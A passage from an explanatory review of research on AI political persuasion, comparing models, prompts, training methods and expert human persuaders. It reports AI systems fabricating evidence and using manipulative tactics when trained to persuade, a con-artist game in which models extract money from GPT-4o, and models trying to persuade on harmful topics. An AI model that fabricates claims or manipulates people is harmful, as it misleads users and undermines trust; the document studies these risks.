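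The researchers tested how far the number of claims could explain differences in persuasion between conditions, meaning particular combinations of model, training, prompt and personalisation. They predicted the average number of claims in each condition, then measured how well this number explained people's opinions after the conversation, relative to the best prediction they could make from all the features of the condition. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation, and 75% among commercial models. These percentages apply to differences between conditions, so they don't show how much facts contribute to one person changing their mind when another doesn't.

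They also don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more confident or better organised. The 24-model experiment has the same problem with task completion.

Making more claims did not always make models more persuasive. Models that stressed other people's agreement made nearly three times as many claims as those with the basic prompt, but were less persuasive. Each claim also seems to add less persuasion when there are more of them. In a set of GPT-4o conversations from the first experiment, the information prompt added 6.4 claims and raised persuasion by 2.7 points compared with the basic prompt, or about 0.4 points per claim. In the third experiment, it added 17.5 claims but raised persuasion by only 2.8 points, or 0.16 per claim.

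Later evidence is mixed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports the importance of facts, since claims predicted persuasion by both people and AI, and listeners found the AI less informative when it was limited to human speed. But *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested an information prompt on GPT and Claude, and it made one substantially more persuasive and the other substantially less. The 27% gain is therefore an average for one set of models, and the same prompt could make another model less persuasive.

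Newer models may also make more claims even when the prompt stays the same. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment that gave a newer model a persuasion prompt and political issues from the British experiments. The model made 2.0 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.7 across all conditions in the earlier study. The newer model is the obvious explanation, but the researchers didn't test an older one for comparison. If extra claims have diminishing returns, three times as many would produce much less than three times the persuasion.

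### The cost in accuracy

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and 81% of them scored as more accurate than inaccurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

Methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. The reward model reduced the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning raised that share by 4.9 points but hardly changed persuasion. The March release of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August release, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

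Among models with the same light training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A developer who uses a larger model to increase persuasion may therefore avoid the loss of accuracy that came with the reward model and the information prompt.

The commercial models show the loss most clearly. These are the third experiment's results with the information prompt, averaged over conversations with and without the reward model:

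| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 |

Grok-3 made the most claims, and more than half of them were inaccurate, but it was hardly more persuasive than the August release of GPT-4o, which made less than a third as many claims. Grok-3's inaccurate claims may have put people off, or it may have argued badly in other ways. GPT-4.5 was as persuasive as the March release of GPT-4o with fewer and more accurate claims, so at least some of the inaccuracy wasn't needed to persuade people.

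AISI suggests that inaccurate claims are a by-product of making so many claims, rather than persuasive in themselves. A model that keeps adding facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material. Two results from Hackenburg and colleagues fit this explanation. After they adjusted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. They also told the large Llama model to use made-up information, and it was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, which is not a significant difference. But this instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

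Even if false claims aren't more persuasive than true ones, people may not resist them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants had roughly one-minute conversations with AI assistants about factual questions. The assistants were no more persuasive when they argued for the right answer than for a wrong one. A developer who trains a model only to change minds therefore can't count on people to be less persuaded by false claims.

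The AI juror in the Old Bailey experiments didn't penalise fabricated evidence either. As Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutors against the stubborn juror, fabricated pieces of evidence rose from about one per case to more than six. Some of this was not deliberate deception, because the models also got worse at recognising their own fabrications. The researchers then trained models to spot fabricated evidence. The models learned to do this almost perfectly, but still used manipulative or deceptive tactics about as often as before.

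Penalising such tactics during training worked better. It more than halved their use, but the models' persuasiveness rose by only about a quarter, far less than without the penalty. Starting the training with honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini improved both results. The trade-off between persuasion and honesty therefore depends partly on how developers train a model, although these experiments have not tested that on people.

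### The strongest combination, and what was left after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive someone could make an AI by choosing the best combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose conditions looked most persuasive. The measured effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with the assigned position, it was 26.1 points. The models in these 500 conversations made 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

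Choosing the right commercial model and asking it for facts was enough to get close to the study's maximum. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5 and the March release of GPT-4o each achieved about 15.5 points, averaged over conversations with and without the reward model or personalisation.

The format mattered about as much as the training. Conversation was more persuasive than a written message by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5. The reported 41% increase for GPT-4o looks too low, because 2.9 points is 48% of the 6.1-point effect reported for its written message.

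A month after the first experiment, they asked participants for their opinions again. Of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, 36% remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. The researchers describe this as durable, and it is a lot for a nine-minute chat. But the static message lasted better:

| Persuasive effect of GPT-4o (points) | Immediately | After one month |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 8.8 | 3.2 |
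| Static message | 6.1 | 3.0 |

After one month, the advantage of conversation had almost vanished. The one-month estimates have margins of error of 1.0 and 1.5 points, so a modest advantage could have remained, but the gap shrank by a statistically significant amount. If the extra points from conversation can fade this quickly, those from better training or a larger model might too. The follow-up covered only the August release of GPT-4o, without a reward model, so there is no evidence yet on whether a more persuasive model's advantage would last a month.

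## Are newer frontier models more persuasive than the ones they replaced?

The leading models of 2025 were much more persuasive than those of 2022, but it is harder to show that each generation improved on the one before. The British comparison of two GPT-4o releases covered only one update to one product. Two American experiments from 2025 tested seven models from four companies in nearly the same way, so they allow a broader comparison.

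### Seven models, two issues

Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le of Yale University ran both experiments for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They recruited 12,988 people in August 2025 and 6,157 in November. Each participant considered either whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour or whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges.

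People in the main groups chatted with a model for up to 500 seconds. In the median August conversation, the model wrote 614 words and the participant 68. Most of the control group watched an unrelated 30-second video. Everyone then rated the policy on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted how many took the model's side. An effect of 20 points means that 20 more people in every hundred took that side, not that average opinion shifted by 20 points.

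In August, the models always argued for in-state tuition and against the higher minimum wage. In November, they argued both sides, but the table covers only the two positions that both experiments tested.

| Developer and models | For in-state tuition, August | November | Against a higher minimum wage, August | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4 | 31.4 | 15.9 | 16.2 |
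| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 20.9 | 25.2 | 14.1 | 13.4 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 19.0 | 22.5 | 11.7 | 14.0 |
| xAI: Grok 4 both times | 18.8 | 19.1 | 12.7 | 10.2 |

The margins of error are between two and three points in August. In November they are about three points for the minimum wage and four and a half for tuition.

The August experiment also compared the models with real campaign advertisements. A 43-second video supporting in-state tuition had an effect of 13.5 points, while the four models averaged 20.3. The minimum wage advertisement failed to load, so the researchers used a result from their own earlier study. The advertisement's effect in that study was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they reweighted its participants to resemble those in the August experiment. The models averaged 13.6 points on the minimum wage.

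That earlier study, which used an older Claude model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that frontier models are now more persuasive than campaign advertisements, and that recent gains in general capability "drive a substantial increase in their political persuasiveness". The first conclusion is reasonable, with the caveat that people spent several minutes with the models and less than one with the advertisement. The second requires a comparison between older and newer models, but neither of the new experiments included the older Claude.

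### What changed in November

The November numbers look higher for tuition, but the researchers had changed the study design as well as the models. In November, everyone talked to a model that argued against their existing view, whereas in August many participants already agreed with the model and so couldn't switch to its side.

Grok 4 was in both experiments, so we can compare each model's lead over Grok 4 with its successor's. This corrects for the change of participants if that change affected all models equally. On tuition, Claude's lead grew from 3.6 points to 12.3, Gemini's from 2.1 to 6.1 and GPT's from 0.2 to 3.4. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead grew from 3.2 points to 6.0 and Gemini's from 1.4 to 3.2, while GPT went from one point behind Grok 4 to 3.8 ahead.

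All six comparisons favour the newer models, but only Claude's gain on tuition is clearly larger than chance would produce, at 8.7 points with a margin of error of roughly seven. All six results are also measured against Grok 4, so if Grok 4 scored low by chance in November, every other model would seem to have improved. On the minimum wage, Grok's own effect fell by 2.5 points, which accounts for most of Claude's gain there and all of Gemini's. When the researchers used the full five-point scale instead of counting supporters, five of the six leads grew and Gemini's on the minimum wage stayed the same.

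Some of the newer models were also not true successors to the ones they were compared with. Gemini 2.5 Flash was Google's faster, cheaper model and not its best, so part of Gemini's gain may come from comparing a small model with a large one. I read all this as modest evidence that the models of late 2025 were more persuasive than those of a few months earlier.

### Does the most capable model persuade best?

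The researchers also averaged the November results across both issues and both sides:

| Model | Release | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 18.7 | 8.7 to 28.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 15.6 | 9.9 to 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 14.7 | 6.5 to 23.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 11.8 | 5.9 to 17.8 |

These intervals are so wide that each contains every other model's estimate, except Grok's, which just excludes Claude's. They are wide mainly because the results varied greatly with the position the model had to argue. Claude's effect was 31.4 points when it argued for in-state tuition with people who opposed it, but 7.1 when it argued against it with people who supported it. Four such results are too few to estimate an average precisely.

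Comparisons on a single issue are more precise. On the minimum wage, with both sides combined, Claude's effect was 16.7 points and Grok's was 10.7, each with a margin of error of less than three points. Claude was therefore probably more persuasive than Grok, but it is unclear from this data whether GPT-5 was more persuasive than Gemini 3.

The ranking does not follow release dates. In November, the oldest of the four models came last, but the newest came third. In August, the newest model, Grok 4, came last on tuition and third on the minimum wage.

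General capability doesn't predict the order well either. Neither Grok 4 nor Gemini 3 came near the top for persuasion. Yet xAI had reported that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3, and the investment firm Bridgewater Associates described Gemini 3 as the largest jump in performance since o3.

A model's developer is a better guide to its persuasiveness than how new it is. Claude had the largest overall effect in both experiments, and Grok was at or near the bottom. Grok-3 also did worse than GPT-4.5 in the British experiments. This would make sense if differences in post-training matter more than differences in general ability, as the British results suggest, but four companies are a small sample.

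Refusals can't explain the ranking, since the models refused only once in the two experiments. But they could distort other comparisons between generations. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever refused, although its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had tried in only 35% of cases. An experiment on such topics could make Gemini look far more persuasive than before when it had only become more willing to try.

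### Why did the information prompt help some models and hurt others?

Half of the conversations in each experiment used a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half used the fact-based information prompt from the British experiments. These are the effects in points, averaged over the positions in each experiment:

| Developer | August, plain | August, information | November, plain | November, information |
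|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 18.5 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Google | 16.4 | 18.2 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| xAI | 14.8 | 15.6 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

In November, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt but the least persuasive with the information prompt. Claude ranked first overall partly because the average includes the information prompt, which suited Claude and made GPT-5, its closest rival, much less persuasive. Someone who wanted to persuade voters would try several prompts and keep the best, and on these figures might well choose GPT-5.

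The drop for OpenAI's models appeared in two models and two separate groups of people, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. The gains for Claude and Grok are small enough to be due to chance.

To find out why some models were more persuasive than others, the researchers had GPT-5 mini read batches of conversations and suggest possible explanations. They merged its suggestions into ten strategies, and GPT-5.2 rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 stood out for calls to action, such as urging people to call their state representative or sign a petition. Each extra point on that rating was associated with an additional shift of 0.38 on the five-point opinion scale. Each extra point for sources and numbers was associated with a shift of only 0.01, which was not statistically significant.

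This suggests that the information prompt made GPT-5 replace an effective strategy with an ineffective one. However, a model may suggest signing a petition because the person has already been persuaded. Similarly, models that often rebutted people had less success, perhaps because people who resist give a model more to rebut. We would see both patterns even if neither strategy changed anyone's mind. Chen, Kalla and Le acknowledge this problem and say that researchers would have to assign the strategies at random to settle it. The change in strategy also does little to explain why Claude and Grok did not become less persuasive, since the prompt moved them towards statistics as well.

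### OpenAI's persuasion tests, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5

OpenAI has a longer record of testing its own models. Until February 2025, it included persuasion tests in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The best-known test used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it.

According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the company collected posts from the forum along with persuasive human replies, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human raters scored the replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, in 3,000 evaluations. OpenAI reported each model's result as a percentile, meaning the probability that a random reply from the model scored higher than a random human one.

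Ars Technica reported the early results in *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*. GPT-3.5, from 2022, was at the 38th percentile. In late 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The smaller o1-mini reached the 77th percentile and o1 the high 80s.

Most of this rise had happened by GPT-4o, which came out before the reasoning models. In the December 2024 results, GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1-preview and o1 were all between roughly the 80th and 90th percentiles. In January 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* put o3-mini in the same range. Better reasoning therefore added little that this test could detect.

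Models may also have been scoring close to the test's maximum, which would leave little room for newer ones to score higher. OpenAI defined clearly superhuman performance as above the 95th percentile. But if one human reply in ten earned the top score of 5, a model that always earned a 5 would beat a random human reply in only 90% of comparisons and tie in the rest. The raters were bystanders judging how persuasive a reply seemed, and OpenAI did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

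A second test avoids the ceiling by having people choose the more persuasive of two political social media posts written by different models. It was meant to show whether new models had overtaken old ones, but the order of o1 and GPT-4o flipped within two months, with o1 winning 47.1% of their contests in December 2024 and 53.3% in January 2025. The difference may be noise, or GPT-4o may have changed, since OpenAI used its latest production version each time.

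OpenAI also had models try to manipulate GPT-4o in two simulated games:

- **MakeMePay:** a model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has $100.
- **MakeMeSay:** a model tries to make GPT-4o say a secret codeword without noticing.

In MakeMePay, o1 obtained a payment in 27% of conversations and a version of o3-mini without safety measures did so in 79%. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that GPT-4.5 succeeded in 57% by asking for very little, often two or three dollars. The models rank differently when measured by the amount of money they obtained. Deep research, an OpenAI agent for online research, got paid less often but took 21% of all the money available, compared with 9% for o3-mini.

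After the first MakeMeSay results, OpenAI noted that "model intelligence appears to correlate with success on this task". Two months later, GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games, while deep research won 24% and did worse than GPT-4o. But deep research ran on an early version of o3 (OpenAI, *Deep Research System Card*, 2025) and was far better than GPT-4.5 at software engineering, scoring 30 percentage points higher on one test of real coding problems.

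The series ended with GPT-4.5. By then, OpenAI had dropped both tests with human raters from the system card and kept only the games. It wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because real-world risk also depends on how people personalise persuasive content, distribute it and repeat it over time. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the risks that its safety framework tracks, so the series has no results for GPT-5 or later OpenAI models.

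### Why results from separate studies don't make a trend

Without one long series, it is tempting to build one by lining up the published experiments in order of date.

| Experiment | Participants | Format | Measure | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 models, spring 2024 | Americans | 200-word message | Opinion from 0 to 100 | 5.8 |
| British experiments, December 2024 to May 2025 | British adults | Nine-minute conversation | Opinion from 0 to 100 | 9.4 |
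| Yale, August 2025 | Americans | Conversation of up to 500 seconds | Share on the model's side | 13.6 and 20.3 |
| Yale, November 2025 | Americans who disagreed with the model | Conversation of up to 500 seconds | Share on the model's side | 11.8 to 18.7 |

The study designs changed along with the models, so the rough tripling in persuasion that appears in the last column between early 2024 and August 2025, and the stall after it, may not be real. In the British experiments, for example, switching from a written message to a conversation added about three points with the same model.

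The size of the effect also depends on how it is measured. A person who moves from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" has moved only a quarter of the way along a five-point scale, but counts as one new supporter. In the August experiment, the models' average effect on views about tuition was 20.3 points when measured by the share of supporters, and 0.57 points on the five-point scale, or about 14% of the scale's full range.

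The choice of issue also affects the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect varied by 24 points between the easiest and hardest positions it argued, while the largest gap between two models arguing the same position was about 12 points. If two research teams test successive generations on different issues, the issues could easily affect the results more than the models do.

A partial remedy is to pool studies that compare AI with people, using the human result as a common yardstick. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven such studies, with 17,422 participants and models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, AI was 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This is good evidence that the average difference in those studies was small, but AI and people were not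 necessarily equally persuasive everywhere, because chance would explain only about a quarter of the variation between results.

The comparison between models is much weaker. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse against people than the GPT-4 models, but the difference was not statistically significant. After the researchers adjusted for subject and for whether the AI could converse, the older models were ahead by 0.22 standard deviations.

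GPT-3's apparent advantage over GPT-4 probably reflects differences between the studies rather than the models. All the experiments with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 used single messages, while GPT-4 wrote single messages only about health and held conversations only about politics. The two generations overlap only in single messages about health, where GPT-3 wrote in favour of vaccination and GPT-4 wrote stories. The adjusted difference therefore depends largely on how the vaccination messages performed against human-written ones, compared with how the stories did. Hölbling and colleagues warn that their combined analysis has too many variables for 12 results and may be fitting noise.

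They also added the studies one at a time in order of date. The average slightly favoured people at first, then moved towards no difference as newer studies were added. Again, this may have little to do with better models, since the newer studies more often used conversation and personalisation. The human comparison also varied, from a person in a live debate to a campaign video, so a model could do worse simply because it faced stronger competition.

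Even organisations that test many models lack a clean time series for persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, tracks most abilities by date. The length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete, for example, doubled about every eight months. For persuasion, the institute instead plots the British results against training compute, which shows the effect of scale but not how quickly released models improved.

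A usable series of experiments would need to include some of the same models each time, as Chen, Kalla and Le did by testing Grok 4 in both of their Yale experiments. Open models are best for this because researchers can keep a copy, whereas a company can change or withdraw a commercial model. The experiments would also need to cover the same issues, or enough issues that no single one affects the results much. The two Yale experiments met some of these requirements for models released in 2025, but newer models have since overtaken all of those.

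## How do AI persuaders compare with skilled people?

Researchers can also track progress by comparing models with people. Human skill changes slowly, so an excellent persuader from 2019 would still be a useful standard in 2026. Experiments so far have compared AI with people ranging from ordinary survey participants to world debating champions.

### The contests before 2026

In 2019, IBM's Project Debater, a system built for formal debates, argued in favour of subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion. Support for subsidies fell from 79% of the audience to 62%, while opposition rose from 13% to 30%. In *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*, a former debater recalls that Natarajan gave fewer facts but framed them more convincingly. This was only one debate, and the machine's side had more support to lose.

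In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64.4% of untied pairs. Without that information, its advantage was not statistically significant, according to the preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). It raised the odds of agreement by 21%, which is equivalent to winning about 55% of untied pairs.

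The human debaters had no financial reason to win. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered human persuaders bonuses and also paid quiz takers for correct answers. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions, and the persuader had to argue for the right answer on some and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% when it was a person.

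Those percentages include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% right, so the change from that figure is more informative:

| Persuader | Change in accuracy when arguing for the right answer | When arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 points | −15.1 points |
| Paid people | +7.8 points | −7.8 points |

A follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open model, found no significant overall advantage over the same human persuaders. Claude's lead over people started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point with each question, mostly when Claude argued for wrong answers, which suggests that quiz takers were learning to distrust it. Claude averaged 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders.

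### The 2026 contests with experts

Neither study used human persuaders who were known to be good at persuasion. Kobi Hackenburg, Caroline Wagner and colleagues recruited such people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which they first posted in June 2026 and revised in November. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

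The first three experiments covered ten British policy positions, such as raising the state pension age or returning the Parthenon Marbles. Listeners rated their agreement from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders came from several groups:

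- **Laypeople** were 132 members of an online survey panel.
- **Tournament winners** were 87 of the best performers from a separate four-round contest, in which 1,154 people competed across 9,475 conversations.
- **Elite debaters** were 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions.
- **Professional canvassers** were 19 people from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations each.

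The researchers tried to help the experts perform at their best. The debaters chose the ten positions by vote, did about eight hours of paid research and held practice conversations. They earned more for each conversation the closer they came to matching AI, as the tournament winners did, and the best competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) | 95% interval for the lead |
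|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

Skill matters among people, since the debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as the laypeople. But the debaters' effect was still less than two-thirds of AI's, which was about 12.9 points in the first experiment.

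AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among listeners who initially opposed the assigned position. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

An average can hide an exceptional individual, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which was 4.0 points below AI. The researchers had adjusted extreme estimates towards the group average, because most people had only a couple of dozen conversations or fewer and some would have been lucky. Without the adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16 if everyone were as persuasive as AI. Some people could still be more persuasive than AI, but they must be rare even among champions.

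### Coaching the debaters

People sometimes improve by studying a machine that beats them, as board game players have. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

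After the coaching, the debaters wrote more like the AI, with 19% more words per message and 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped. It lasted eight hours, which is little time to change habits built over an average of nearly nine years, and the experiment can't show what a year of practice against AI would do.

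### Slowing the AI down

The debaters could copy the AI's style but not its speed. In the first experiment, their replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. At their pace, the debaters would need more than eight minutes for a reply of that length.

To find out how much this mattered, the researchers added a restricted AI to the second experiment. It waited about 92 seconds before each reply and had to write messages of human length. The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers set a new limit each day:

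new limit = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of planned conversations already completed. Suppose the debaters average 50 words, and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. Its new limit is (50 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or about 43 words, which would bring its final average down to 50.

Under these restrictions, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one.

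At similar length, then, the models argued about as well as the best human group in the study, and the unrestricted AI's lead over that group came from writing more. Multiplying average message length by the average number of turns gives roughly 1,900 words per conversation for the unrestricted AI and 290 for the coached debaters. The AI used more than six times as many words to produce about 1.4 times the effect.

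Volume probably doesn't explain all of AI's lead over less skilled people. The restricted AI matched debaters whose effect was 9.7 points, compared with 6.9 for canvassers and 4.7 for laypeople. It would probably have beaten both of those groups, though the researchers didn't test it against either directly.

The coached debaters were as persuasive as the restricted AI while making less than half as many fact-checkable claims. The AI made about 12 per conversation, and the debaters made between four and five, judging by the size of their increase. The debaters must have done something else well, perhaps choosing better points or answering the listener more directly. When the researchers compared people and AI at the same number of claims, people were 1.4 points more persuasive, although the interval just included zero.

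The restriction changed length and delay together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. Length looks more important, because the restricted and unrestricted AI had almost the same number of turns per conversation, so the delay did not make the AI reply less often. But people enjoyed the restricted conversations less, and waiting a minute and a half for each short answer may have annoyed them.

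*This House Debates AI* (2026) also suggests that AI and expert humans argue about equally well. A language model competed with people in Oxford-style debates, and five raters judged each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than people for presentation, including clarity and confidence, but about the same for evidence and convincingness. Raters can think a debater performed better without being persuaded, but their own views tended to shift towards the side they thought had won.

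Which contest is fairer depends on the question. A campaign that uses AI has no reason to slow it to typing speed, so the 4.1-point lead in the unrestricted contest is the better measure of what AI can do in a text conversation. The tie in the restricted contest is more relevant to whether AI has discovered arguments that expert humans can't match, and it provides no evidence that AI has.

The experiment's interface may also have exaggerated the human disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and people could not type while waiting for a reply. A professional who answers the same objections every day could otherwise paste in prepared paragraphs, which would make up some of the difference in the amount of text.

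Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, finds the results hopeful. In a commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), he argues that if persuasion requires evidence, reality limits what people can be persuaded of. His argument depends on the evidence being true. Some models in the study were more accurate than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate.

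### Canvassers and real donations

Persuading strangers is the canvassers' job, but they did no better than the tournament winners and slightly worse than the debaters. They had a week to prepare and no practice conversations. Their experience was also in fundraising, so they may have been able to use few of their skills in a typed argument about the monarchy or Ukraine.

The fourth experiment suited them better. Eighteen canvassers from the same firm, AppcoUK, asked people to donate to Save the Children. The firm had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. The canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. After the conversation, each listener could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

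In the November version of the paper, AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers did, compared with 10.8 pence more in the June version. Measured against the control group, AI's effect was more than three times the canvassers', so the canvassers added at most about seven pence per person.

These are tiny sums, and participants had only just received the money from the researchers. AppcoUK's canvassers had previously raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Someone who gives away 30 pence of an unexpected pound may respond differently when asked for £36.50 of their own money. The experiment shows that AI's lead extends beyond answers on an opinion scale, but it provides little evidence about larger or regular donations.

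Listeners also rated the AI higher on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including emotional appeals and help with planning when to donate. Its instructions covered only one of the seven. It may have used the others unprompted, or people who liked the conversation may have rated it highly on everything.

In September 2026, the researchers invited all the participants back. Those from the donation experiment received another £1 to divide, a median of four and a half months after their conversation. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. Changes in political opinion had also faded substantially, whether a person or an AI had caused them.

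### Did the newer models do better?

The researchers used six models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. Two are from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, so the results might show whether each company's newer model is more persuasive than its older one.

In *Import AI 462*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reports that the two Claude models were the strongest persuaders in the June results, followed by the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers chose Opus 4.6 for the donation experiment because it was what the paper describes as the "consistently best-performing" model. Anthropic's newer model may therefore have improved on its older one, Opus 4.1. But GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 are also newer than Opus 4.1, and neither outperformed it. As in the Yale experiments, the developer seems to predict persuasiveness better than the release date does.

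The models' average effect doesn't show much progress either. The September survey took place a median of ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and five months after those in the third, so the conversations date from around November 2025 and April 2026. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 came out in early 2026, so they almost certainly first appeared in the third experiment. That experiment used three models, and the other one was probably Grok 4.20.

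Adding AI's lead to the human persuaders' effect gives an AI effect of 12.9 points in the first experiment, 13.8 in the second and 12.8 in the third. All three experiments used the same issues and persuasion strategy. If the third experiment did use the newer models, they were about as persuasive as the older ones.

This is weak evidence that progress had stalled. With margins of error like those in the table, a gain of one or two points could easily go unnoticed, and each experiment had different listeners and a different mix of companies. OpenAI also kept updating GPT-4o after its 2024 release, and the earlier British experiments suggest that such updates can make it much more persuasive.

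The prompt may also have affected the results. The researchers told every model to persuade with information, because that strategy had worked best in the earlier British experiments. But in the Yale experiments, GPT-5 was much less persuasive with this instruction than with a plain one. If the same is true of GPT-5.4, its result understates how persuasive it can be, and any improvement over GPT-4o would be hard to see.

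The human groups aren't a fixed standard for comparing the models, because none repeated the political task unchanged. The laypeople and tournament winners took part only in the first experiment, the debaters returned only after coaching, and the canvassers argued about politics only in the third experiment. A direct test would have the same debaters and both generations of models compete to persuade listeners during the same weeks.

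The contests also don't show when AI overtook skilled people. Nobody had tested language models against elite debaters under these conditions before October 2025, so an earlier model might have won too. In typed conversation, AI had become more persuasive than these experts by the end of 2025 at the latest.

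## How does the growth of persuasion compare with the growth of reasoning and coding ability?

AI's lead over champion debaters shows how persuasive it has become, but not whether its persuasion is improving as fast as its other abilities. Reasoning and coding have both improved quickly, and researchers measure them far more often than persuasion.

### General capability in late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* by Epoch AI's Lee. Thirteen months earlier, GPT-5 had led with 150.

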